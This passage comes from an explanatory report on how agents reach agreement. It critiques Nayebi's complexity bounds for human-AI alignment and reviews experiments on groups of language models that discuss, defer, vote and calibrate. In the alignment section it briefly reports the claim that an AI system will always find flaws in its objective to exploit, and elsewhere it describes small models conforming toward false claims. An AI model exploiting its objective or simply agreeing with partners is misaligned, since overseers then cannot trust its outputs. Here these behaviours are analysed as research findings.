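The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a much simpler rule in 1974. As Kearns and colleagues describe it, each agent repeatedly replaces its belief with a fixed weighted average of its neighbors' beliefs. This leads to consensus on many networks, but the agents never check what evidence a neighbor's belief is based on or whether they have already counted that evidence.

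Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each have an independent test that is right 80% of the time, and the disease has a prior probability of 1/2. Alice's and Carol's tests are positive and Bob's is negative, so Alice and Carol start with an estimate of 0.8 and Bob with 0.2. Bob talks to Alice and Carol, who don't talk to each other. At each step, everyone replaces their estimate with the plain average of their own and those they hear.

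They converge on (2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8)/7, or about 0.54. Bob's test gets more weight than each of the other two only because he is in the middle. Pooling the three tests gives 0.80, because the negative test cancels out one of the positive ones. If all three tests had been positive, averaging would have left everyone at 0.80, while pooling would have given 0.98.

Bayesian agents on the same network need four messages. Alice tells Bob 0.80. Bob combines this with his own test result and tells Carol 0.50. Carol adds her test result and replies 0.80. Bob knows her figure already includes his evidence and Alice's, so instead of averaging, he adopts it and passes it on to Alice.

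Averaging works better when everyone starts with an independent, unbiased estimate of the same number, such as the weight of an ox. Random errors then tend to cancel out, and later work showed that on some networks the consensus approaches the truth. But agents following DeGroot's rule cannot tell whether they are on such a network.

### Many questions and no shared prior

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) applies agreement protocols to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. In its setup, N agents, some human and some AI, must agree on M questions. Each question could be how well an action meets one objective, such as honesty or privacy. Every pair of agents must end up with estimates within ε of each other on every question, with a total failure probability of δ. The agents may start with different priors over the D possible states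 that matter to each question.

The revised version, Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, lays out the procedure for one question as follows:

1. The agents send their estimates along spanning trees, as in Aaronson's protocol, and rule out states.
2. After each round, they check whether a single prior could account for everyone's current beliefs.
3. If not, they keep talking. If so, they all adopt that prior and use Aaronson's protocol to reach agreement.

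Step 2 can succeed for agents who started with different priors. Suppose there are three states. Alice knows that the state is 1 or 2 and thinks state 1 is three times as likely. An agent in Bob's position who couldn't tell state 2 from state 3 would consider them equally likely. A prior of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 for the three states fits both sets of odds. Alice and Bob may have disagreed about other odds at the start, but their evidence has made those irrelevant.

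Nayebi argues that this takes at most on the order of N²D messages. While the agents disagree, he says, some agent must rule out a state within about N messages. Each of the N agents can split its cells at most D − 1 times, so there are at most N(D − 1) splits, each taking at most about N messages.

This argument seems to need an extra assumption. Suppose there are two states, neither agent has any evidence, and Alice gives the first state a probability of 0.7 while Bob gives it 0.3. Nothing they say can reveal anything about the state, so they will never rule one out, and no single prior will ever fit them both. The procedure can work only if the agents' evidence is rich enough to remove every such conflict, or if they are willing to compromise on a prior.

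For N agents and M questions, Nayebi's upper bound is on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. The first term covers the messages needed to build the priors, and the second covers those needed to agree afterwards. The second term is larger than necessary because it uses Aaronson's limit with δ² in place of δ. Aaronson's own formula gives M²N⁵/(δε²) instead. For five agents, ten questions and ε = δ = 0.1, this reduces the second term from about 780 billion messages to about 310 million. But D usually matters most. If a state consists of 40 yes-or-no facts, D is about a trillion.

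The paper also proves lower bounds, which apply to the hardest questions and priors:

- Any protocol needs on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits.
- If the agents' final beliefs may be no further apart than their priors were, the bound becomes MN²(ν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures the distance between the priors. In this result ν is at most 1, so it adds very little.
- If the agents first build a common prior in a particular way, and each bit can change the relative likelihood of two states by only a limited factor, the bound becomes MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)).

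The N² in these bounds is doubtful. It comes from adding up a minimum for every pair of agents, but one message can help many pairs. Suppose each of five agents has a random number between 0 and 1, and they want to agree on the average to within 0.001. Four of them can send their numbers to the fifth, who sends back the average. Ten bits per message is enough, so the eight messages take 80 bits in total. N agents need only 2(N − 1) messages this way, so the total number of bits grows roughly in proportion to N.

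### What the bounds mean for alignment

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable", and that people should instead agree on a small set of objectives. Nayebi also argues that agents who learn from samples will miss rare, harmful states when D is large, so an AI system will always be able to exploit flaws in its objective somewhere. Human oversight should therefore focus on the most dangerous situations rather than try to cover everything equally.

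The general lower bound is too small to support the first conclusion. Even with the doubtful N² and a constant of 1, the bound for getting 100 agents to agree on 1,000 values to within 0.01 is about 66 million bits, or 8 megabytes. Agreement could require far more communication, but a minimum of 8 megabytes doesn't show that the task is intractable. The bound becomes unmanageable only if M is enormous. Nayebi mentions the possibility of a separate objective for every state, but doesn't show that human values are like this.

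The bound that includes D is large enough, but it covers only agents who reconcile their priors in one particular way. It also describes the worst case, in which agents may have to reconcile the odds between any two states separately. People's beliefs usually have more structure. Two people who disagree about how far to trust a newspaper may disagree about thousands of its reports, and settling the first disagreement could settle most of the others.

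Nayebi argues that if agreement is hard for ideal agents, practical settings "can only be harder". This is true of any given question, since limited agents can do no better than ideal ones, but the questions people face may be easier than the ones in the proof. Finding out which values have the structure that makes agreement hard would take evidence about human values, which the paper's theorems don't provide.

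The model makes alignment look easier than it is, because each objective is a fixed function of the state and the agents differ only in their beliefs about that state. Two people who agree on every fact may still want different things, and exchanging estimates won't change that unless they treat their moral disagreement as uncertainty about a shared answer. Conversation calibration can't easily help either, because there may be no outcome that shows whose values were right.

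The advice about rare dangers is better supported, because it doesn't depend on agreement theory. If a harmful situation comes up once in a million cases, a random sample of 100,000 cases has about a 90% chance of missing it. Testers who have some idea where the danger lies are more likely to find it by looking there.

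## Running the exchange between language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can take turns stating estimates as Alice and Bob do, and developers already have groups of them discuss a question before answering it. The theorems don't guarantee that this will help, because they assume agents whose estimates are calibrated, who work out what a partner's estimate implies, and who start with different information. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 cast some doubt on whether language models meet each of these conditions.

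### Two tasks called "agreement"

Researchers use "agreement" for two tasks. In one, the agents estimate something that has a right answer, such as the chance of rain, and try to reach the same estimate. In the other, they can settle on any shared value, such as a time to meet.

Aumann's theorem and the protocols in this report concern estimates. When agents only have to agree on a value, and any value is acceptable, they have no evidence to pool. Even if they know all the proposals, they need a convention for picking one.

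In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether language models can settle on a common value. They gave each agent in a group a random starting number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent proposed a number with a short justification, saw the other proposals and voted to stop or continue. A run ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all the agents then held the same number and it was one of the starting numbers.

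Some runs included saboteurs. In the 600 cooperative runs there were none, yet only 41.6% succeeded.

| Cooperative runs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4 (both models) | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 (both models) | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, warned that saboteurs might be present | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, not warned | 75.4% |

Many of the failed runs ran out of time. Once every model has announced a starting number, they could agree immediately by all following a rule such as "take the lowest". The experiment therefore mainly shows that these models are poor at finding a convention, and is only weak evidence of how well they exchange beliefs. Berdoz and colleagues tested only these two small models from 2025, and the larger one did so much better that the results may not apply to newer systems.

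A group's agreement may not last. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents answer a math question with 17, 17 and 13. After they read each other's reasoning, one agent switches from 17 to 13, so the majority now has the right answer. A system that stopped at the first majority would have returned 17.

Unlike the number game, these questions have right answers, so stopping early can reduce accuracy. On school mathematics problems, three models that stopped as soon as two of them agreed were right 85% of the time. When the same answer had to keep its majority for two rounds in a row, they were right about 98% of the time. Requiring three or four rounds took longer and did not improve accuracy further. Across their experiments, Ruan and colleagues used small open models as well as GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and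 Claude Haiku 4.5, but not the largest models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

### Why a choice reveals less than a probability

In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) asked what two agents should tell each other when they can't share everything they know. They compared naming the best answer with stating probabilities.

They start with a puzzle in which naming the best answer is not enough. Alice knows the signs b₁ and b₃, and Bob knows b₂. Each sign is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the probability that the answer is "yes" is

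1/2 + 0.20 × b₁ + 0.15 × b₁b₂ + 0.10 × b₁b₂b₃.

Suppose the signs are +1, −1 and +1. The probability is then 0.45, so "no" is the better answer.

| Message | If they exchange probabilities | If they exchange only choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Alice) | 0.70 | Yes |
| 2 (Bob) | 0.55 | Yes |
| 3 (Alice) | 0.45 | Yes |

Alice learns from Bob's 0.55 that b₂ is −1, because he would otherwise have said 0.85, but she learns nothing from his "yes", which he would have said either way. Agents who exchange only choices end on the worse answer a quarter of the time in this puzzle, however long they talk.

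Probabilities lose this advantage if they are biased. Shi and colleagues model an agent who misjudges its own evidence and also leans toward its partner's last figure:

report = 1/2 + c × (own estimate − 1/2) + λ × (partner's figure − 1/2).

An honest, calibrated agent has c = 1 and λ = 0. Suppose instead that Bob has c = 1/2 and λ = 1. After Alice's 0.70, he reports 0.725 when he should say 0.55, and 0.875 when he should say 0.85. Alice expects either 0.55 or 0.85, so when she hears 0.725, she takes it for a rough 0.85 and draws the wrong conclusion about b₂.

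A program can use records of past cases to correct Bob's bias. Among the cases in which Alice's estimate was 0.70 and Bob's was 0.725, the answer was "yes" 55% of the time, so the program can replace his 0.725 with 0.55 before she sees it. It needs both estimates because Bob's bias depends on the one Alice has just given. This is *conversation calibration*, applied to the estimates by a separate program.

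### The maze experiment

Shi and colleagues then had pairs of language models solve mazes together:

1. Each maze is a grid of six by six cells with one correct path from the top left corner to the bottom right. Each model sees a different half of the cells, so the two together have the full map.
2. Before every move, the models take turns sending four messages. Each prompt (the text given to the model) contains the model's own half of the map, the moves so far and the partner's latest message.
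3. The pair then makes the move that the last speaker thinks best. A single wrong move ends the attempt, so a pair succeeds only if every move is right.

The experimenters compared several kinds of message. A model could name its preferred move or state a probability for each of the four directions. The experimenters could also ask it the same question ten times and send the share of answers that named each direction. Or they could correct the stated probabilities before passing them on, using a small neural network trained on 100 other mazes with known solutions. The network's only inputs were the speaker's stated probabilities and the partner's previous ones, not the maze itself.

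The models were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Each condition covered 30 mazes, with ten attempts at each. Three of the models did no better when they stated probabilities than when they named a move, and GPT-4.1-mini did only slightly better. Correcting the stated probabilities at least doubled every model's average success rate after four messages, and the corrected probabilities were also much better calibrated.

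Much of this gain may come from telling the models which moves are common, not from helping them learn from each other, so it may be weaker support for the theory than it seems. Because the goal is at the bottom right, the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues therefore tried a crude rule that replaced a model's probabilities with 50% for down and 50% for right whenever the model favored up or left. The rule did about as well as the trained correction for GPT-5.4-nano, but the trained correction was slightly better for GPT-5 after several messages.

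Asking ten times was a good substitute for the correction with GPT-4.1-mini, though it took ten answers per message. With GPT-5.4-nano, it was no better than asking for probabilities once. A model can keep giving the same wrong answer, so its consistency doesn't reliably indicate how likely it is to be right.

Both models tested, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, had success rates close to zero when they could send their full responses, including any reasoning they showed. GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it had the whole map. The prompt included instructions to share information about the maze and to hurry, but no instruction to copy out the half of the map each model held. Free conversation worked poorly under those instructions, but sharing evidence could still work, since a program that merged the two halves would have given either model the whole map.

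The exchange worked better with small networks that Shi and colleagues trained for these mazes. Success rose steadily over four messages when the networks exchanged probabilities, but not when they exchanged moves. In one example, the first network assigned a probability of 49% to the wrong move and 39% to the right one. Its partner assigned 89% to the right move, and the first network then raised its own probability for that move to 99%. When the experimenters deliberately made the reports overconfident and deferential, success fell sharply, and a correction based on both agents' figures reversed nearly all of the drop. The ready-made models stayed far below this level even with corrected figures.

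Stated probabilities may be more reliable on other tasks. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro forecast 202 real events from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. The groups' forecasts were reasonably well calibrated both before and after discussion, but only in the ordinary sense, which is a weaker condition than conversation calibration.

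### What models do with a partner's figure

In the standard protocol, a listener considers what the speaker would have said in other circumstances. A language model could instead average the two estimates, adopt its partner's, or tend to agree.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small open models revise a probability estimate after hearing a partner's. Dhayalkar wrote each conversation so that the model appeared to have already given a figure, such as 35%. A partner then gave its own figure, and the model answered again. The experiment used every combination of seven starting figures and seven partner figures, with 45 claims and four ways of wording the partner's message. Including tests in which no partner spoke, there were 73,080 exchanges. For each exchange, Dhayalkar averaged all possible two-digit answers, weighted by the probability the model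 gave each, rather than relying on one written answer.

The comparison was with DeGroot's averaging rule, which makes three assumptions about these updates:

- The new figure lies between the two old ones. Depending on the model, between 22% and 68% of the updates fell outside that range. Some models drift even when no partner speaks, and allowing for this reduces the share to between 4% and 38%.
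- The average of the two agents' figures stays the same. It moved by between 0.07 and 0.25 per exchange.
- Wording doesn't matter. In simulated groups of Qwen2.5-3B, the average final figure was 0.30 when agents spoke assertively and 0.61 when they hedged.

Models also moved *away* from their partner in 5% to 24% of the exchanges where the two figures were at least 0.30 apart.

A perfect Bayesian would also break the first two assumptions. When Alice and Bob see heads on separate tosses, both raise their estimates from 2/3 to 3/4. A perfect Bayesian can also move away from a partner's estimate. In the earlier example about whether two 60% coins land differently, Alice's estimate of 0.40 reveals that she saw heads, so Bob, who has tails, moves from 0.60 to 1. Dhayalkar's results therefore rule out averaging, but they don't by themselves show that the models reason badly.

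The direction of the changes is more worrying. Agents who weigh evidence should tend to become more confident in true claims and less confident in false ones. The next table shows how far the pair's average moved on true claims and on popular misconceptions, such as the belief that goldfish have a three-second memory.

| Model | Shift on true claims | Shift on false claims | Do large simulated groups mostly come to believe the false claims? |
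|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.229 | +0.248 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.100 | +0.096 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.003 | −0.070 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.069 | −0.025 | Yes |
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.102 | −0.015 | Yes |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.107 | −0.040 | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.187 | −0.088 | No |
| Mistral-7B | +0.050 | −0.084 | No |

The two smallest models became more confident by about the same amount whether a claim was true or false, so they were agreeing rather than weighing evidence. Llama-3.1-8B became more confident in true claims and less confident in false ones.

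Dhayalkar also ran real groups of twelve agents for eight rounds. On false claims, the average final figure was 0.79 for Gemma-3-4B, 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.14 for Llama-3.1-8B. These groups discussed only two of the fifteen false claims. This may explain why Qwen2.5-7B's groups came to believe them even though the model's average shift over all fifteen was slightly negative.

Changing who could talk to whom moved the final figure on false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. The simulations, with 10,000 agents, gave the same result. This is consistent with the theorems about networks, which limit how long Bayesian agents need to agree, but it means that a better network won't make up for agents who respond badly to each message. The models had between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Dhayalkar could not test much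 larger ones such as GPT or Claude in the same way, because their developers often don't make the necessary probabilities fully available.

Ruan and colleagues studied deference by showing Llama-3.1-8B the answers and reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and showing DeepSeek-R1 those of Llama. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama changed 64 of its 100 answers, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 79%. DeepSeek-R1 changed one answer. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, Llama's accuracy rose from 3% to 54%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 70% to 72%.

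Ruan and colleagues conclude that weak models learn from good reasoning and strong models filter out bad reasoning. But a weak model would also improve by deferring to a partner that is usually right, and a strong model would also stay the same if it ignored its partner. On MMLU, Llama ended well above DeepSeek-R1's own score of 62%, so it must have done more than copy. The AIME result is what partial copying would produce. A better test would pair a model with a confident partner that is often wrong.

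None of these experiments tests whether a model infers what estimate its partner would have given if the partner had seen different evidence. That inference let Bob learn from Alice's second "1/2" in the four-state example.

### Whether different models know different things

Two models with different halves of a map clearly have different evidence, but two models that answer the same question from memory may not, since they learned from much of the same text. If they agree, counting their answers as independent opinions repeats the mistake of counting one coin toss twice.

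Models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

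Using models from different companies may not solve this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, with no publicly known link between them. More accurate models made more similar errors, and so did models with shared characteristics. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which had 15 small models make rough numerical estimates, found no clear difference in how similar the errors were between models of the same family and models of different families. The models' average errors on each question correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures that give less weight to extreme cases. Averaging the 15 models would have cut the bias to about a quarter of its size if their errors had been independent, but it hardly reduced the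 bias on three of the four sets of questions.

Some of these correlations come partly from how error is measured. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for all three models, and this alone makes the errors correlate. The errors of the two independent medical tests from earlier, each right 80% of the time with a prior of 50%, correlate at 0.64 on this measure. Some of the models may also have seen the answers to some questions in training. So the forecasts probably share information, but much less than one might infer from a correlation of 0.8.

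### Discussion or a vote

If models share most of their knowledge, discussion may add little to a simple vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared voting with and without discussion on seven sets of test questions. Five copies of a model answered each question, then either voted immediately or read each other's responses and revised their own for several rounds before voting.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
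|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five copies, two rounds of discussion | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five copies, five rounds of discussion | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Five copies, vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting scored higher than discussion on average for both models, and longer discussions lowered the scores. But for Qwen, nearly all of the difference came from simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of discussion scored 76%. On the other six sets, both methods averaged about 73%. Voting also accounted for most of the gain when Choi and colleagues tried the larger Qwen2.5-32B.

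The result follows from a model in which each agent's belief works like a tally of past answers. Suppose an agent's tally is three right and two wrong, so it gives the right answer with probability 60%. It then sees five answers from agents like itself and adds them to its tally. On average three of the five are right, so the tally becomes six right out of ten, which is still 60%. Particular groups may move toward the right answer or away from it, but the average probability of a right answer across groups stays the same.

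A vote makes better use of the same answers. If five agents are each right 60% of the time, independently, a majority is right 68% of the time. If discussion first brought all five to the same answer without changing the average, the group would be right only 60% of the time. (When there are more than two options, a vote among enough agents helps as long as the right answer is the most likely one, even if its probability is well below 50%. If a wrong answer is more likely, a vote can make the group worse.)

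In the theorems, by contrast, exchanging estimates improves accuracy. In the four-state example, the probability that Alice gives to what actually happens rises from 1/2 to 3/4 on average, because Bob has evidence that she lacks. In the model of Choi and colleagues, the agents only see more samples of a belief they already hold, and treat those samples as if they were new evidence.

Discussion should therefore help when something in it points toward the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares the tally model with another theory from 2025, which gives conditions under which discussion beats a vote. According to *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), discussion helps in the tally model if agents give more weight to confident answers and confident answers are more likely to be right. A more varied group is more likely to include someone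 who starts with the right answer, though variety does not change how beliefs move. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) proves a similar result for models trained in a way that makes them better at criticizing the answers they read. These benefits again depend on reliable confidence or judgment, which Shi and colleagues often found missing.

The forecasting study by Schneider and Schramm is closer to an agreement protocol, because its models exchanged probabilities. Three models made separate forecasts, read each other's figures and reasons, and forecast again. The study compared the median of the second forecasts with the median of the first, to test whether discussion improved on simply combining the separate forecasts. It measured accuracy by *log loss*, which is lower when forecasts give more probability to what happened.

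| Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Three different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Three different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Three copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Three copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Different models improved by about 4%, but copies of one model did not improve. Only the change in the first row is statistically significant (p = 0.017), and Schneider and Schramm did not adjust for making four comparisons. A standard adjustment would raise the p-value to 0.068, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The extra information also did not improve the models' forecasts, so the experiment can't show whether discussion helps models pool what they know.

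Ruan and colleagues found a much larger benefit on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, where groups that discussed their answers scored 47% to 49.5%, compared with 18% for the best single model. They did not report what a vote on the first answers would have scored, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from discussion.

### A checklist for running and logging an exchange

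1. Decide whether the question has a right answer. If any common value will do, give the models a rule for choosing one, since the groups in the experiment by Berdoz and colleagues often failed to find their own.
2. Merge the evidence with a program where possible. GPT-5.4-nano could solve most mazes from a full map but almost none through free conversation.
3. Save every model's first answer before it sees any others. Compare the final result with a vote or median of those answers, which discussion often failed to beat in the tests by Choi and colleagues.
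4. Ask for a probability for each option, and correct the figures using past cases with known answers. Base the correction on both the speaker's figure and the partner's previous one, as Shi and colleagues did.
5. Test the correction on new cases, and against a crude rule based only on how common each answer is. In the mazes, such a rule did as well as the full correction for one model.
6. Before using a model in a group, give it a partner's opinion on claims known to be true and claims known to be false. Repeat the test without a partner. A model that becomes more confident in both kinds of claim, as Dhayalkar's two smallest did, is only agreeing.
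7. Keep the wording of messages fixed and record it, because a change of tone alone moved the final figures in Dhayalkar's simulations.
8. Measure how often two models make the same mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes all pairs of answers in which at least one is wrong, and counts the share in which both are wrong in the same way. If that share is high, treat the models' agreement as little more than one opinion.
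9. Fix the number of rounds in advance, or require the same answer to survive at least two rounds, which raised accuracy from 85% to 98% for Ruan and colleagues.
10. Log the model versions, the information each model received, every original and corrected figure in order, and the eventual outcome. Add to the log without overwriting it, as Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, propose for AI agents' reasoning, though they have not yet tested their format. Without the original figures and the outcomes, nobody can fit the correction in item 4 or measure the shared errors in item 8.
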